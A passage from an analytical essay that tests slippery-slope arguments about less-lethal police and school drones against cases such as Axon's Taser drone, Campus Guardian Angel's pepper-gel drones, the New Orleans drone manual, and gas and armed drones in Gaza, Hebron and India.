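Less-lethal drones would create companies, police units and trained pilots with a stake in armed drones, but not all of them would want the drones to carry guns. SIG Sauer makes guns, so it could profit from each step toward arming drones with them. Axon makes Tasers, so police drones with guns would compete with its main product. Skydio sells the aircraft and has pledged not to arm them itself. EFF does not cite any company lobbying for guns on police drones, so for now this part of the argument is based on incentives.

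Volokh suggests a rule of thumb for voters who are short of time: be wary of even a modest proposal from a group that also wants the extreme one. This rule would make a Taser drone from a gun company more suspect than the same drone from Axon. The rule is crude, because a company's aims can change when its market changes.

Legislators also judge a movement's strength by its most recent fight. The backlash against Axon's school drone suggested that arming drones was politically dangerous. If schools in Florida and Georgia now use armed drones without a similar backlash, officials elsewhere may conclude that the opposition has faded, even if nobody's opinion has changed. This is probably the best reason for EFF to object to a program in only a few schools.

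### Changing the weapon and the pilot by degrees

People pay less attention to small changes than to large ones. Volokh's example is a ban on a rare type of rifle, which most voters would ignore because neither they nor anyone they know owns one. Journalists also lose interest in the sixth or seventh step of a long process.

The weapons on armed drones can change in small steps, from pepper gel to Tasers to rubber bullets to guns. Separately, control of the drones can shift gradually from remote operation to autonomous firing.

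The arms industry has already gone far along the second route. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace group PAX, treats automatic landing and navigation as mostly unproblematic. One maker of ground vehicles told PAX that its work on autonomy was "only for the mobility". Other products come much closer to choosing their own targets. Israel Aerospace Industries describes its Mini Harpy as a weapon that waits in the air for a target to appear and then destroys it within seconds. PAX helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so it is not a neutral judge of these companies, but the product descriptions come from the manufacturers.

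A long series of steps also weakens the critics' argument, because each step might not happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that police put guns on remotely operated drones, then a 50% chance that they let software propose targets, and then a 50% chance that they let it fire. Without less-lethal drones, suppose the chance of the guns would have been 30%, and the later chances the same. The probability of lethal autonomy is then

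with less-lethal drones: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

without them: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%

In this invented example, less-lethal drones raise the chance of remotely operated guns by 20 percentage points but the chance of lethal autonomy by only 5. A critic therefore has a stronger case when warning about police drones with remotely operated guns than about ones that kill autonomously.

The gap would be smaller if police automated the less-lethal drone first. A department might let software fire a Taser, on the grounds that a mistake would rarely kill anyone. A rule that covers only lethal force would not apply. Once the software had a track record, the department would only need to change the weapon. Jungherr and colleagues found that removing human control reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, which suggests that starting with less-lethal weapons would meet less resistance.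 Their non-lethal examples were much milder than a Taser, though, so the difference might be smaller for real weapons.

### Why the less-lethal line might hold

San Francisco's reversal is some evidence that the public will defend a line between less-lethal and lethal machines. The supervisors had approved deadly force by robots, and protests made them withdraw it within a week. Handheld weapons in Britain provide longer-term evidence, since many police officers there carry Tasers but most still don't carry guns. International law has also kept a line between using tear gas in policing and using it in war.

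In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh notes that a middle position can fail because it is too much trouble to administer. A ban on drones with guns is easy to enforce because an inspector can look at the drone. A rule that a human must decide every shot is much harder to check, because an operator with only seconds to approve a target may be exercising little judgment. A rule that allows only "less-lethal" weapons is also hard to check, since federal agencies disagree about what the term covers. A short list of permitted weapons would probably last longer than a rule based on that term.

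A firm ban on the next step can also make the first one safer to accept. Volokh points out that a constitutional right to own guns might lead some gun owners to tolerate registration, because they would no longer fear confiscation. A city worried that street cameras will lead to face recognition could buy cameras that don't work with it. Police could buy drones whose mounts can't hold a gun. A company that wants to sell only less-lethal drones would lose little by supporting such limits.

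Less-lethal drones might make lethal ones less likely. A department with a drone that could reliably stun a barricaded gunman would find it harder to justify sending a bomb. But if the drone failed in a well-known case, people might demand a stronger weapon. Critics can't count both outcomes as support for their argument, so they would need to say in advance which one they expect.

### War came first

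Armed drones have mostly moved from war to domestic use, the opposite of the direction critics fear. Campus Guardian Angel, for example, got its idea from Ukraine. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, observed after the Dallas killing that debate about robots using force had until then mostly been about war. The surveillance balloons EFF cites as an example are also military equipment brought into domestic use.

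This weakens the argument about cost in particular. Armies have already paid to develop drones that can fire guns, so school drones do little to make the engineering cheaper. They could still reduce the local work of training pilots, writing procedures and persuading a city council.

Armies may also develop lethal autonomous weapons for reasons that don't depend on what police or schools use. Slijper writes that armies want these weapons because they can react faster than people, keep soldiers out of danger, and operate where an enemy makes remote control impossible. PAX examined 50 arms companies in 2019 and rated 30 of them a high concern because they worked on relevant technology and did not explain how they would keep humans in control.

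Fear of rivals has a large effect on public opinion. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first. In the nine-country survey, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see a dangerous technology as one their country can't do without. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

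So there is little reason to think that less-lethal police drones will do much to bring about lethal autonomy in war. They could have more effect at home, where police have no foreign rival to keep up with. Americans seem willing to limit lethal autonomous weapons even in war. According to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a bipartisan majority favored an international treaty banning them.

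### How to tell these explanations apart

Police departments with only camera drones might also go on to buy drones with guns, so a useful study would compare them over several years with departments that have pepper-spray drones.

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Less-lethal drones lead to lethal ones | Departments with less-lethal drones ask for guns more often than similar departments with camera drones |
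| The less-lethal line holds | Both kinds of department rarely ask, even when guns for drones are cheap and available |
| War drives the change | Both kinds start asking at about the same time, after a war or a new military product |
| Less-lethal drones replace lethal ones | Departments with less-lethal drones ask less often |

Departments that choose armed drones may already be more willing to use force, which would make the drones look more influential than they are. A state could avoid this by choosing at random among the departments or school districts that apply for a pilot program. Police chiefs' written requests for guns on drones would also help show whether acceptance carried over from less-lethal weapons or came from the example of war. A chief might, for instance, cite a good record with pepper gel or the use of drones in Ukraine.

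That comparison would take years, because few departments have armed drones of any kind. Researchers could test the effect on attitudes much sooner by randomly assigning people to read about schools that have used pepper-spray drones for years or about schools with camera drones, then asking everyone about police drones with guns. With about 1,530 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 40% to 45%. Reading about drones is a weak substitute for living with them, so finding no effect would be less informative than finding a clear rise.

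## Armed robots and drones in American policing and schools

Nobody has run such a study, but a handful of American cases since 2016 allow a rougher test. If less-lethal machines make lethal ones easier to accept, the lethal ones would come later, and officials who want them would cite the less-lethal ones as a reason. Who decided to fire in each case also matters.

### Robots carrying explosives

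In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, then held out inside a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it toward Johnson and set off the charge, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

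People made every decision in Dallas, including the decision to kill. The police improvised the weapon that night rather than progressing to it from robots armed with Tasers or pepper spray. They used a robot that normally kept officers away from bombs to keep them away from a man with a rifle. A ban on less-lethal weapons for robots would have made no difference, but the rule EFF now wants, against using multi-purpose robots to hurt anyone, would have prohibited the killing.

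In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors gave and then withdrew permission for police to use similar robots as weapons. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots, but they wanted to be able to send one with an explosive charge when lives were at risk and nothing else would work. Only a few senior officers could have approved this.

San Francisco's supervisors were debating lethal force from the start, and the police already owned the robots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation credits the city with being the first to change its policy to ban police from using deadly force through robots. If critics are right that acceptance of less-lethal robots carries over to lethal ones, banning only deadly force is risky, because a few years of less-lethal use could weaken support for the ban.

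### Axon's Taser drone

Axon's plan to put a Taser on a drone is unusually well documented because most members of the company's AI Ethics Board publicly criticized it. Axon had appointed the 12-member board, which included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, to critique its ideas. The board could only advise, but Axon had followed its advice before, for example by keeping facial recognition off its body cameras.

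Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on the Taser-armed drone, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon was then proposing a limited pilot in which police would use the drone only when it might spare an officer from firing a gun. This is about as close as a real proposal gets to using a less-lethal weapon purely as a replacement for gunfire. The board still voted 8 to 4 against it in the spring of 2022. Members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need.

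On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, describes a proposal to store drones in school ceilings in cases resembling smoke detectors. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot elsewhere would fly the drone to the attacker. The drone would have a loudspeaker for giving orders and up to four Taser darts. If the Taser failed, the pilot could ram the attacker with the drone.

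Smith had imagined a faster version in *The End of Killing*. In the book's fictional attack on a daycare center, software recognizes the sound of gunfire and releases a drone within a second. More software finds the muzzle flash, and police fire the Taser remotely within about two seconds of the first shot. A person still decides whether to fire, but has almost no time to think about it.

Within weeks, the proposal had expanded from a substitute for police gunfire to equipment for schools and other public places. This was a kind of slippery slope, but both uses involved a Taser, and Axon never proposed a gun.

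Nine board members resigned on June 6, including the chair, Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives their reasons. Axon wanted to surround likely targets with cameras that streamed in real time and to monitor the feeds with AI. The board had warned the company against persistent surveillance for years, and the members expected such surveillance to harm communities of color and others that police already watch heavily. They also thought the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings and would distract from better remedies. Axon had also broken its commitment to consult them, in a way many of them saw as "trading on the tragedy" of the recent shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

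The members who resigned objected mostly to things that would have been just as bad if nobody had ever built a lethal police drone. They did not argue that Taser drones would lead to drones with guns.

Smith told the Associated Press that he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the Uvalde police, who waited more than an hour before killing the gunman. Friedman replied in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to offer, so no emergency justified bypassing the board. Smith paused the project within four days of the announcement.

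Axon did not give up the idea of a Taser drone. In September 2022, it set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives. In April 2023, it said it saw opportunities in "less-lethal robotic payloads", which were still an early concept. That July, it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots that The Markup describes as a military drone maker. Sky-Hero already sold a distraction device as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. Axon pledged never to build lethal drones. In September 2023, a spokesperson said the company had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring one.

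To make the case for the project to shareholders, Axon used the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings to estimate how many could be averted. It estimated that a better handheld Taser with a longer range could reduce these shootings by around 40%, that police could likely have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them, and that the two together might avert up to 72%. If these figures are right, adding drones would avert up to about 32 percentage points more for a department that already had the better Taser, rather than 57. Even that is probably generous, because the drone might not work every time police used it. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

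Axon's position in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. Its drone business has grown, but with camera drones. According to EFF, Axon has reported that its platform for sending drones to emergency calls is one of its fastest-growing lines. Its 2023 statements, which left the Taser drone project open but gave no date, are probably still the best guide to its intentions. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

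### Pepper-gel drones in schools

Four years after Axon's pause, a much smaller company, Campus Guardian Angel (also called Mithril Defense), installed a very similar system. It keeps its drones in boxes on school walls. As in Axon's plan, a teacher presses a panic button and a remote pilot takes control of the drones. Marston and Smith have even made the same comparison, likening their drones to a fire sprinkler. The main difference is that Campus Guardian Angel uses pepper gel instead of a Taser.

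The company had no contracts in April 2025, when Magill interviewed Marston for *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (2025). Florida approved money that June. Marston told The Center Square that Georgia took perhaps 120 days to go from a first conversation to funding a pilot. By July 2026, at least nine schools in three states were due to have the drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026).

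| State | Schools | Who pays | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Deltona High, Boyd H. Anderson High and Godby High | The state, $557,000 | Deltona first; the other two due by fall; $564,000 more approved for the following school year |
| Georgia | Five schools | The state, about $550,000 | Due to start during the 2026–27 school year |
| Colorado | John Adams Academy, a public charter school | The school | Planned for the academy's first year |

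DroneXL (2026) named five Georgia high schools in June, but the Inquirer reported in July that the state had not finalized the list. In Texas, where the company is based, the Boerne school district has hosted tests without signing a contract. Parents near Houston have raised more than $200,000 to bring the system to a local high school.

The state money comes to about $186,000 per school in Florida and $110,000 in Georgia. The company's price has apparently gone up too. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* gives it as about $8 per student per month, double the figure Government Technology reported. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would pay $96,000 a year, or $96 per student. That is less than half the average cost of a full-time security officer, which Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, estimated at $220 per student per year.

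#### What the drones carry

Accounts of the drones' weapons differ. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in late 2025 the sequence was sirens, then pepper balls, then flash-bang grenades, then ramming. *Drones to fight school shootings?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn, describes drones that spray pepper gel and fire no projectiles. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), published the same month, describes pepper balls. The difference matters for safety because a pepper ball is also an impact round and can injure an eye in ways that a spray of gel may not. The company told The Washington Times that its insurance covered up to $5 million for each bystander hurt by a flash grenade or pepper round.

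Ramming is probably the most dangerous thing these drones do, and the force of impact could vary widely across the reported weights and speeds. A two-pound drone at 50 miles an hour carries about 230 joules of kinetic energy, roughly twice as much as a 90-mile-an-hour fastball. A six-pound drone at 70 miles an hour carries about 1,330 joules, nearly six times as much as the lighter drone. The person hit would not absorb all of that energy, because a plastic drone may break or bounce off. Still, someone should measure the head injuries ramming can cause before calling it less-lethal.

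The drones also have trouble reaching people. Blad reports that they can't fly through closed doors, and that the spikes they carry for breaking windows don't work on glass coated with ballistic film. Safety consultants often advise schools to lock their doors and strengthen their windows, which also makes it harder for the drones to get through the building.

Deltona's drones don't cover the whole school. A company representative said in WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* that the aim was to pick "a few strategic locations". The school has 13 boxes of three drones each, in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria, gym and several classrooms. Whether a drone can reach an attacker within the promised 15 seconds therefore probably depends on where the attack starts.

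#### Who decides to use force

The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorize force against a shooter. Six months later, Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, said that if an attacker was already shooting people, his team would go straight to ramming or pepper gel. Both statements can be true if the officer approves within seconds or has approved in advance. But advance approval would let the pilots use force on whomever they took to be the shooter.

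In Georgia, state representative Matt Dubnik, who chairs the House subcommittee on education spending, said the pilot would include schools without resource officers, the police who work on campus. At those schools, either an officer elsewhere would have to authorize force from a video feed or the company would have to decide. Marston told Magill in 2025 that the company was still working out who would take responsibility for using the weapons. No public account seems to settle how this will work in Georgia.

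Bill King, the company's co-founder, told Agence France-Presse that people are reassured that human pilots, rather than artificial intelligence, fly the drones. AI may still influence whom the pilots go after. Volusia County's schools, which include Deltona High, already use software that scans camera footage for guns. King said in ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026) that if someone takes a gun out of a truck in the parking lot, the software gives the company "a location and a picture of the guy." A person still decides what to do next, but a picture sent with an alert could mislead a pilot, much as false dispatch reports misled the officers in Taylor's experiment.

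The company already envisions using the drones for somewhat more than school shootings. Marston told the Inquirer that they wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could if a student pulled a knife. The company has also demonstrated the drones live to oil and gas producers, financial firms and retailers, according to TechSpot. Critics predict this kind of spread, although here it involves taking the same weapons to new places rather than introducing deadlier weapons.

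#### What the trials can show

Nobody had used the drones against a real shooter when the schools were preparing to open in 2026, so the evidence consists of exercises run by the company. The company tested the drones in an abandoned Austin school in 2024 and had given 25 demonstrations around the country by early 2026. In January 2026, police officers and other responders joined drills at a Texas high school, where the drones searched for threats and carried medical supplies to actors playing the wounded. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) describes a May exercise in Deltona in which three drones circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it.

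These exercises can test how quickly a drone arrives and whether officers can work alongside it, but they use a dummy as the attacker, so they can't test how a real one would react. The whole approach depends on that reaction, because King's theory is that a shooter who fights the drones or runs from them is not shooting people. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms in a crisis, told The Washington Times that any distraction is better than nothing, but that a killer can keep shooting through it.

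Kenneth Trump, president of the consultancy National School Safety and Security Services, asks how a drone pilot would tell the shooter from an armed officer or a staff member trying to stop the attack. He wants independent tests before schools buy anything. This request seems modest, although his firm sells advice that competes with technology for school budgets.

Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times to threats, and survey parents, students and staff about whether they feel safer. The response times could be useful. The incident count will say almost nothing about shootings. The Washington Post has recorded 435 school shootings since the Columbine attack in 1999, or about 16 a year. If the country has roughly 100,000 schools with equal risk, the wait for a shooting at one of the nine drone schools would average

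100,000 ÷ (16 × 9) ≈ 700 years.

Even if the true rate were several times higher, a trial of a year or two would almost certainly end without a shooting, whether or not the drones worked. The survey, though, will produce results immediately, so Florida could easily expand the program because people like the drones, without learning whether they work. The state approved the second $564,000 before Deltona's drones had been used.

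Trump describes a pattern in school security that fits this worry. A few schools join a pilot, national news coverage makes it look as if many schools are adopting the product, and the company uses the coverage to sell more. The product would then become normal without anyone having weighed the evidence. Trump doesn't claim to have shown that this happened here, but calls for journalists to investigate.

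Parents seem to be starting to get used to the idea of drones in schools. Jessica Clayton, who has two children at Deltona High, called it "a little nerve-racking at first" but hoped it could be a positive influence. Nicole Lawrence, who learned from television that her child's school near Atlanta might get the drones, was unsure they would work but willing to give them a chance. Debbie Hixon, whose husband died in the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, told WTXL it was hard to support the drones "until you see it in action". Three interviews can't establish what parents in general think, but none of these parents had seen evidence that the drones stop attackers, and none rejected them.

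In mid-October, Roebuck was still describing what the company aimed to do with the Deltona drones. No results from the first term appear to be public.

### A broken taboo and a draft manual

In 2020, Skydio pledged not to arm its drones and promised to "oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Bry backed away from limits on military customers in the June 2026 podcast interview. According to 404 Media, he said that Skydio had no business dictating to the military how to use its drones. He thought the people risking their lives should decide, and pointed out that terrorists don't care about a company's policy.

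Read narrowly, Skydio's pledge only bars the company from arming its drones itself, so it can keep the pledge while a customer attaches a weapon. But Bry's reasoning would be hard to limit to the military, because police officers risk their lives too. If Skydio ever lets police arm its drones, it will probably use the same argument. Police would then have gained armed drones through an argument first made for soldiers, not through the use of pepper gel.

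A few days later, the New Orleans police department, which buys Skydio's drones, briefly published rules that allowed armed drones. Its 2024 drone manual had banned weapons "of any kind". On April 16, 2026, a councilman asked whether any drones in the French Quarter were armed, and a police captain said no. A new version of the manual, dated June 21, allowed weapons on drones if the police superintendent approved in writing. On June 24, the city council voted 4 to 3 to spend $250,000 on more Skydio equipment for the French Quarter, after police said those drones would not be armed.

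A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and began calling council members. The manual disappeared from the department's website on June 30. A replacement dated July 1 bans weapons and hazardous materials. The department told 404 Media that it would not arm its drones and that the June manual was a draft for review. It did not answer questions about how or why the draft had been published.

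The draft may reflect a real wish to arm drones, or someone may have copied language from elsewhere without much thought. The timing suggests that the activists' calls helped get the language removed, but the department says it was reviewing the manual anyway. A single edit changed the draft from allowing no weapons to potentially allowing any weapon, not just Tasers or pepper spray. The only safeguard was the superintendent's signature. The council's majority was one vote, so a public argument about armed drones that week might well have changed the result.

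### The spread of camera drones

Armed police drones remain rare, but unarmed ones have spread quickly. In drone-as-first-responder programs, drones kept at fixed docks fly to emergency calls and often arrive before officers. The pilot usually can't see the drone directly, so the police need a waiver from the FAA. The FAA granted 976 waivers for such programs between 2018 and April 2025, when it made the process faster. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers under the new process, according to EFF.

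An agency with a waiver may not have a working program, and some of these agencies are fire departments. Most of the country's police agencies don't have a program. But an agency that sets one up will have paid for much of what an armed drone needs, and its officers will be used to sending a machine first. EFF also notes that the programs increasingly rely on software to fly the drones. Drone flight is therefore becoming automated in ordinary police work before most departments have considered arming the drones.

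The main uses of these drones suggest how police might use armed ones. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's program that found drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. Few of those calls would have led an officer to draw a gun, so putting Tasers on the drones would have replaced little gunfire while giving police many more opportunities to use force, often against people in a mental health crisis.

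The waivers are also the clearest example here of regulators relaxing a rule to accommodate an existing practice. Matthew Guariglia, the EFF analyst, told 404 Media that companies were selling police drones that could fly for miles when the law still required pilots to keep them in sight. He said the sellers "would just shrug" when asked about the rule. The FAA has since made exceptions routine. Guariglia fears that the federal ban on arming drones with dangerous weapons could weaken in the same way. That could happen, but relaxing a flight safety rule is easier to defend than allowing police to shoot people from the air.

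### Lethal force came first

None of these cases shows the sequence that Premise 3 predicts, in which less-lethal machines arrive first and help lethal ones to follow. Dallas police killed a man with a robot six years before Axon announced its Taser drone. San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal robots five months after that announcement, but they were considering bomb robots that the police already owned, and the angry reaction to Axon should have made them more cautious. The New Orleans draft appeared as Florida and Georgia were preparing to put pepper-gel drones in schools, but the police did not cite the school drones or any other less-lethal machine as a reason.

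This is weak evidence against the premise, because the schools' drones are so new. If a few years of living with drones that fire pepper gel makes people more comfortable with police drones that carry guns, the effect could not have appeared by the end of 2026. The cases do show that police can use lethal machines without first using less-lethal ones, since police in Dallas needed only a suitable robot and an emergency.

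Public opposition was also more effective than one would expect from a slippery slope argument. It reversed San Francisco's policy, stopped Axon's school project and probably helped remove the New Orleans wording. But people could object only to what they knew about. Axon announced its plan on Twitter, and San Francisco's supervisors voted in public. In New Orleans, the permission was in a manual that hardly anyone would have read if one activist group had not been checking.

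The change between 2022 and 2026 is the best evidence of normalization in these cases. When Axon proposed remotely piloted less-lethal drones for schools, it had to pause within days. When Campus Guardian Angel offered a similar system, two states paid for it, and Florida later paid for more. People may have grown used to the idea, as critics would say, but other differences could also explain the change. Pepper gel sounds milder than a Taser, Campus Guardian Angel had no ethics board whose members could resign and draw national press coverage, and its drones arrived after four years of war in Ukraine had made small attack drones familiar. If the war changed people's minds, Axon's proposal did little to make the later system acceptable.

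## Remote and automated force at borders, in occupied territory and at protests

People who objected to armed police machines in San Francisco and New Orleans could put pressure on officials they had elected, but people at a border or under occupation usually can't. The force using the machines there may also switch between acting as police and acting as an army. If less-lethal machines lead to lethal ones, it should happen soonest in places like these. In Gaza, drones dropped tear gas on protesters in 2018, and within six years witnesses were describing small drones that fired bullets, which is the order critics would predict.

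### Tear gas over Gaza

In March 2018, the Lebanese channel al-Mayadeen showed dozens of Palestinians running from a drone that was dropping gas canisters near the Gaza fence. An Israeli army spokesman said the drone belonged to the Border Police, a branch of the national police that often works alongside soldiers (DroneDJ, 2018). The Border Police declined to comment. Later that month, its deputy commissioner told a television channel about plans to use a gas drone at protests on March 30, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters*.

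AFP's *Israeli drone drops tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018) reports that a drone released about ten canisters from a height of 10 to 20 meters and that the falling containers injured a number of people. A canister that falls that far lands at roughly 30 to 45 miles an hour, so the impact alone can injure someone. One Israeli model, the Cyclone, carried nine light aluminum cartridges, according to Middle East Eye, perhaps partly to reduce this danger. Police appear to have flown the drones and released the gas by remote control.

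The army soon had its own gas drone, the Sea of Tears, which drops standard tear gas canisters on people approaching the fence. Lieutenant Colonel Mikki Barel told the defense publication Jane's that the border protests had made the army ask how to deal with new threats "and still keep them non-lethal", and the drone was one result.

The shooting at these protests continued despite the use of gas drones. Live ammunition killed about 200 Palestinian protesters and injured thousands, according to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights. The drones may have prevented some gunfire, but nobody can tell how much. They also let police gas people who had been hard to reach before. A foreign correspondent saw a drone drop gas about 500 meters inside Gaza, over a communal tent of women and children who were not protesting. In that case the gas added to the force used instead of replacing gunfire, because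 nobody would have had a reason to shoot at the tent.

In 2022, Israeli police began using gas drones inside Israel too, on citizens. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights describe this as part of a pattern, since sponge-tipped bullets and a foul-smelling spray called skunk water had also spread from the occupied territories to Israel.

### The turret in Hebron

In 2022, the Israeli army installed a remotely controlled turret over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where Palestinians often clash with soldiers. The turret can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a copy of a Haaretz newspaper article, reports that the army promised to use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. Vice reported that an army spokesman also ruled out "remote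 control of live gunfire".

By November, there were also turrets over the crowded Aroub refugee camp. Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reports that the turrets use artificial intelligence to track targets, and that Israel says they save Israeli and Palestinian lives. Residents said the guns fired without warning and often covered hillsides in tear gas, according to Vumetric's *Israel sets robotic target-tracking turrets in the West Bank* (2022). If the turrets did fire tear gas, the army had either dropped its limit to sponge-tipped bullets or applied it only in Hebron.

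As far as public accounts show, the software keeps the gun on a moving person and a soldier decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon would also need to choose the person, which is harder than following someone a soldier has chosen. But a soldier may find it easier to fire when the screen shows that the software has locked onto someone.

There appears to be no public count of people hurt by the turrets. ZNetwork reports that sponge-tipped bullets fired from other launchers have killed some Palestinians and caused others to lose an eye. Amro, a Hebron resident who passes through the checkpoint every day, told ZNetwork that each time he fears the gun is pointing at him. The turret can therefore affect people it never shoots, including those who never protest.

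### Small drones that fire bullets and drop grenades

NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) collected accounts of small drones firing rifles during the war that followed Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel. An 18-year-old said that one shot at his family when they returned to a bombed building to recover relatives' bodies. A British surgeon described drones firing on people who were trying to enter a hospital in November 2023. According to SOFX, more than a dozen witnesses gave similar accounts over five months. SOFX also reports that Israel had not confirmed using such drones in Gaza and denied targeting civilians.

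The evidence is stronger for drones that drop grenades, because it comes from soldiers. Abraham (2025), in *‘Like a video game’*, interviewed seven soldiers and officers who had served in Gaza. They said troops on the ground manually flew Chinese commercial drones to keep Palestinians out of areas the army had ordered them to leave. "Whoever they spot, they kill," one soldier said, in an account that ZNetwork republished. He said the army assumed anyone still there was either "not innocent" or would learn through bloodshed to leave.

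Syed, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal Precision Without Accountability*, looked for medical evidence of the rifle drones. Syed, an American emergency doctor, documented 18 children with gunshot wounds at hospitals in Gaza in August and September 2024. People who brought the children in blamed drones in 90% of the cases. In three cases with scans, the bullet had entered at roughly 30 to 60 degrees, which the researchers consider too steep for a sniper on Gaza's flat ground.

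The angles suggest that a drone fired but don't prove it. A scan shows the bullet's path through the body, so a child who was bending or lying down could have a steep wound from a rifle on the ground. The bullets were also types that Israeli soldiers fire from ordinary rifles. The researchers respond that children were arriving with single shots to the head during an evacuation, when no Israeli ground troops were in the area. On one such day, at least seven came in within a few hours. This and the witness accounts make it likely that drones shot some of these children, but Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of the practice is still unclear.

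Oversight of small armed drones is weak because one soldier can launch and fly one from a rooftop without involving a higher command center. Large military drones, by contrast, need crews, and their strikes often need approval from senior officers.

### Did the gas drones lead to the armed ones?

The units involved only partly link gas drones to armed ones. The Border Police flew the first gas drone and the army then developed one, so the idea passed from police to soldiers. But there is no public evidence that the people who flew or designed gas drones went on to work on armed drones.

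The drones provide a stronger link between less-lethal and lethal force. Anthony Aguilar, a retired US Special Forces officer who guarded aid sites in Gaza in early 2025, told Syed and colleagues that he regularly saw the Israeli army fly drones over crowds waiting for food. He said the same drones carried a rifle, a rack of small bombs, a loudspeaker or pepper spray, depending on the mission. If he is right, the army could switch from less-lethal to lethal force by changing what was attached to the drone. But this is one man's account, and it shows that the army used both kinds of weapon at the same time, not that it accepted one because of the other.

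The suppliers' history mostly suggests that lethal technology came before its less-lethal uses. Smart Shooter, which makes the Hebron turret, also makes an armed drone, the SMASH Dragon. But much of its business is in aiming systems that help soldiers hit moving targets with rifles, so the turret looks like a less-lethal use of technology for killing. Syed and colleagues also cite a news report from January 2022, before the turret appeared in Hebron, about an Israeli drone that could fire a sniper rifle in flight.

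The order of events in Gaza is weak evidence in any case, because engineering alone could explain it. A drone can drop a gas canister on a crowd without careful aim, but a drone that fires a rifle has to hold steady against the recoil. Engineers would probably have built the gas drone first even if attitudes had not changed.

That explanation doesn't cover grenades, since releasing one is much like releasing a gas canister. The army's experience with the Sea of Tears could have helped it drop grenades from drones. But Islamic State fighters didn't need to practice with tear gas before dropping grenades from hobby drones in Iraq, which they were doing by early 2017, a year before Israel's first known gas drone.

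The war probably explains the army's shift from gas to grenades better than familiarity with gas drones does. In 2018, the army used gas, among other means, to keep people away from a fence. In 2025, it used grenades to keep people out of evacuated areas. The tasks were similar, but by 2025 the army was fighting a war and treated people in those areas as enemies. Years of using gas drones may have made the change easier, but establishing that would require army records or testimony showing that officers cited the gas drones when they asked for armed ones.

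### Gas drones in India and Albania

On February 13, 2024, farmers from the Indian state of Punjab tried to march to Delhi, and police in the neighboring state of Haryana stopped them at the state border. The police used water cannon and tear gas, and dropped some of the gas from drones at the Shambhu crossing. The drones seem to have been remotely operated. According to ETV Bharat, officials counted 24 injured police officers, while farm leaders claimed more than 60 injured protesters. *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border* (Nagpal and Rahar, 2024) put the number of injured farmers at 110 or more. These figures cover every weapon the police used, so they can't show whether gas from drones was more dangerous than gas from launchers.

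The drones also crossed the state border from Haryana into Punjab, which officers on foot would have noticed. Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reports that a Punjab official wrote to ask his counterpart in Haryana to stop sending drones to drop gas on people inside Punjab. Haryana's home minister said he was surprised by the objection, according to The Tribune's *Haryana hits back after Punjab objects to use of drones*. A 17-year-old protester from Amritsar told the People's Archive of Rural India that he had used kites to bring the drones down.

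When farmers tried to march again that December, Haryana police used tear gas and water cannon at the same crossing. The Wire reported that farm unions claimed 15 injuries, including a serious one to a man struck by a gas shell at high speed. Ten months after the gas drones appeared, police were still using the same kinds of weapon, and there is no sign that they moved on to armed drones.

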